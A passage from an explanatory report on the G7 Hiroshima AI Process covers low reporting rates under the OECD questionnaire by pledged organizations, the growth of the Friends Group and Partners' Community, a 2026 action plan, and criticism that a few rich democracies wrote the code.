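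Nine organizations from the first round had not submitted a second report: ABEJA, AI21 Labs, Amazon, KYP.ai, Milestone, Preferred Networks, SoftBank, TELUS Digital and West Lake, a small American research and education service. By 19 November all nine had gone more than a year without reporting, which is one of the grounds for delisting. Their old reports were still on the OECD's public list, but this does not show whether the organizations were still listed under the brand.

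The OECD announced at the May launch that more than 50 organizations had pledged to complete the new questionnaire. The published list has 56 names, of which 21 had reported by 19 November. The 35 that had not reported include many small French firms, but also large companies such as Amazon, Capgemini, SoftBank and Zalando. Another 14 organizations, including Anthropic, Hitachi and NTT, reported without being on the list.

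Six months after the launch, fewer than two in five of the organizations that had pledged to report had done so. In early 2025, 12 of the 13 companies that had promised to report did so in less than three months. The two groups are not quite comparable, because most of the 13 were large companies with staff whose job is to write such documents. The organizations that have not reported have not broken their pledge, because it set no deadline. The OECD had only encouraged them to submit by 1 September if they wanted to be included in its next analysis.

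That analysis does not appear to have come out yet. It should be more informative than the first one, since the OECD can count ticked boxes, compare organizations with the same role, and see whether the 16 returning organizations changed their answers. Comparing answers between years will be harder because the questionnaire changed. For example, a company that ticks "bug bounty" in 2026 may have had one in 2025 without mentioning it.

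In October 2026, the G7 chair's statement on frontier models listed the framework among the existing tools that members could build on. But it gave ministers only the information that companies had chosen to report, and none about Meta or xAI.

### The Friends Group

In May 2024, at an OECD meeting in Paris, Kishida launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a voluntary group of countries that support the process. It began with 49 countries and regions, according to Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off*. CFISS's *Shaping Global AI Governance* notes that most of them were OECD members. In February 2025 Japan added a Partners' Community for companies, international bodies and civil society groups.

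| Date | Friends Group | Partners' Community |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 49 countries and regions | Not yet founded |
| October 2025 | 57 countries and one region | 26 organizations |
| March 2026 | 66 countries and regions | 38 organizations |
| August to October 2026 | 69 countries and the EU | 52 organizations |

The October 2025 figures come from *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025), by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, and the latest figures come from 春夏冬. The group now includes more than a third of the world's countries, but not China or Russia. China's absence matters most, because its developers are major competitors of American ones and its government is promoting its own international AI organization.

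Members promise only to support the "spirit" of the process. They do not have to turn the code into law or get their companies to report. This has made the group easy to enlarge, but it also makes the group's size poor evidence of whether anyone follows the code.

At a meeting in Tokyo on 16 March 2026, the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) announced an action plan for the following year. Its governance work includes workshops on the OECD's questionnaire, seminars and a joint study of how the Hiroshima texts fit with other countries' rules. Its work on using AI includes courses from the World Bank and Japan on skills, infrastructure and AI for local languages.

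Some of the projects are specific and useful. Singapore and Japan, for instance, will compare the code with the AI guide of ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian countries. A company in Singapore could see which parts of the guide already cover what the G7 wants. SaferAI, a European non-profit, planned a workshop on estimating large-scale risks from the most capable models.

Other entries mostly describe what organizations were doing anyway. Anthropic's entry lists its Transparency Hub and other existing publications, and Autodesk's begins with what the company has done "to date". Only three of the annex's 20 entries come from governments or their agencies, in Singapore, Thailand and Japan. The plan does not set a target for how many organizations should report, or ask any government to encourage its developers to report.

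### Rules written by a club

Critics can object that a few rich democracies wrote rules for everyone else, and the facts largely support that objection. The G7 consulted few other governments before it published the code, and the Friends Group began six months after the text was final. The code has not been revised since, so countries that joined later have had no chance to change the wording.

Supporters answer that the code is voluntary and can help governments with few experts of their own. The World Economic Forum (2025) calls the process a flexible way for countries still building AI institutions to align with shared principles before they regulate. A small country could spend years drafting its own list of what developers should do, and much of it would probably be similar. Most of the eleven actions, such as testing systems before release and protecting them from theft, are hardly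 specific to rich countries.

Countries can agree on principles and still have different priorities. A West African government might care most about whether a chatbot works safely in Hausa or Yoruba, but the code does not mention languages. Version 2.0 of the questionnaire does include an option on testing in under-represented languages and cultures. The OECD took it from commitments companies made at a 2026 AI summit in New Delhi, which suggests that countries outside the G7 can influence the reporting even though they did not write the code.

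So far the countries that joined later have supplied few reports. No organization from Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia had reported by 19 November 2026, and India was the only country from the Global South on the OECD's list. Eligibility may be part of the reason. Membership of the Friends Group is not one of the conditions that Bogen and colleagues describe, so a country can join the group and still have companies that are unable to report. A bigger reason is probably that most of these countries lack advanced AI developers. For their governments, it is more useful to know whether the foreign companies whose models their citizens use have reported, and Meta has not.
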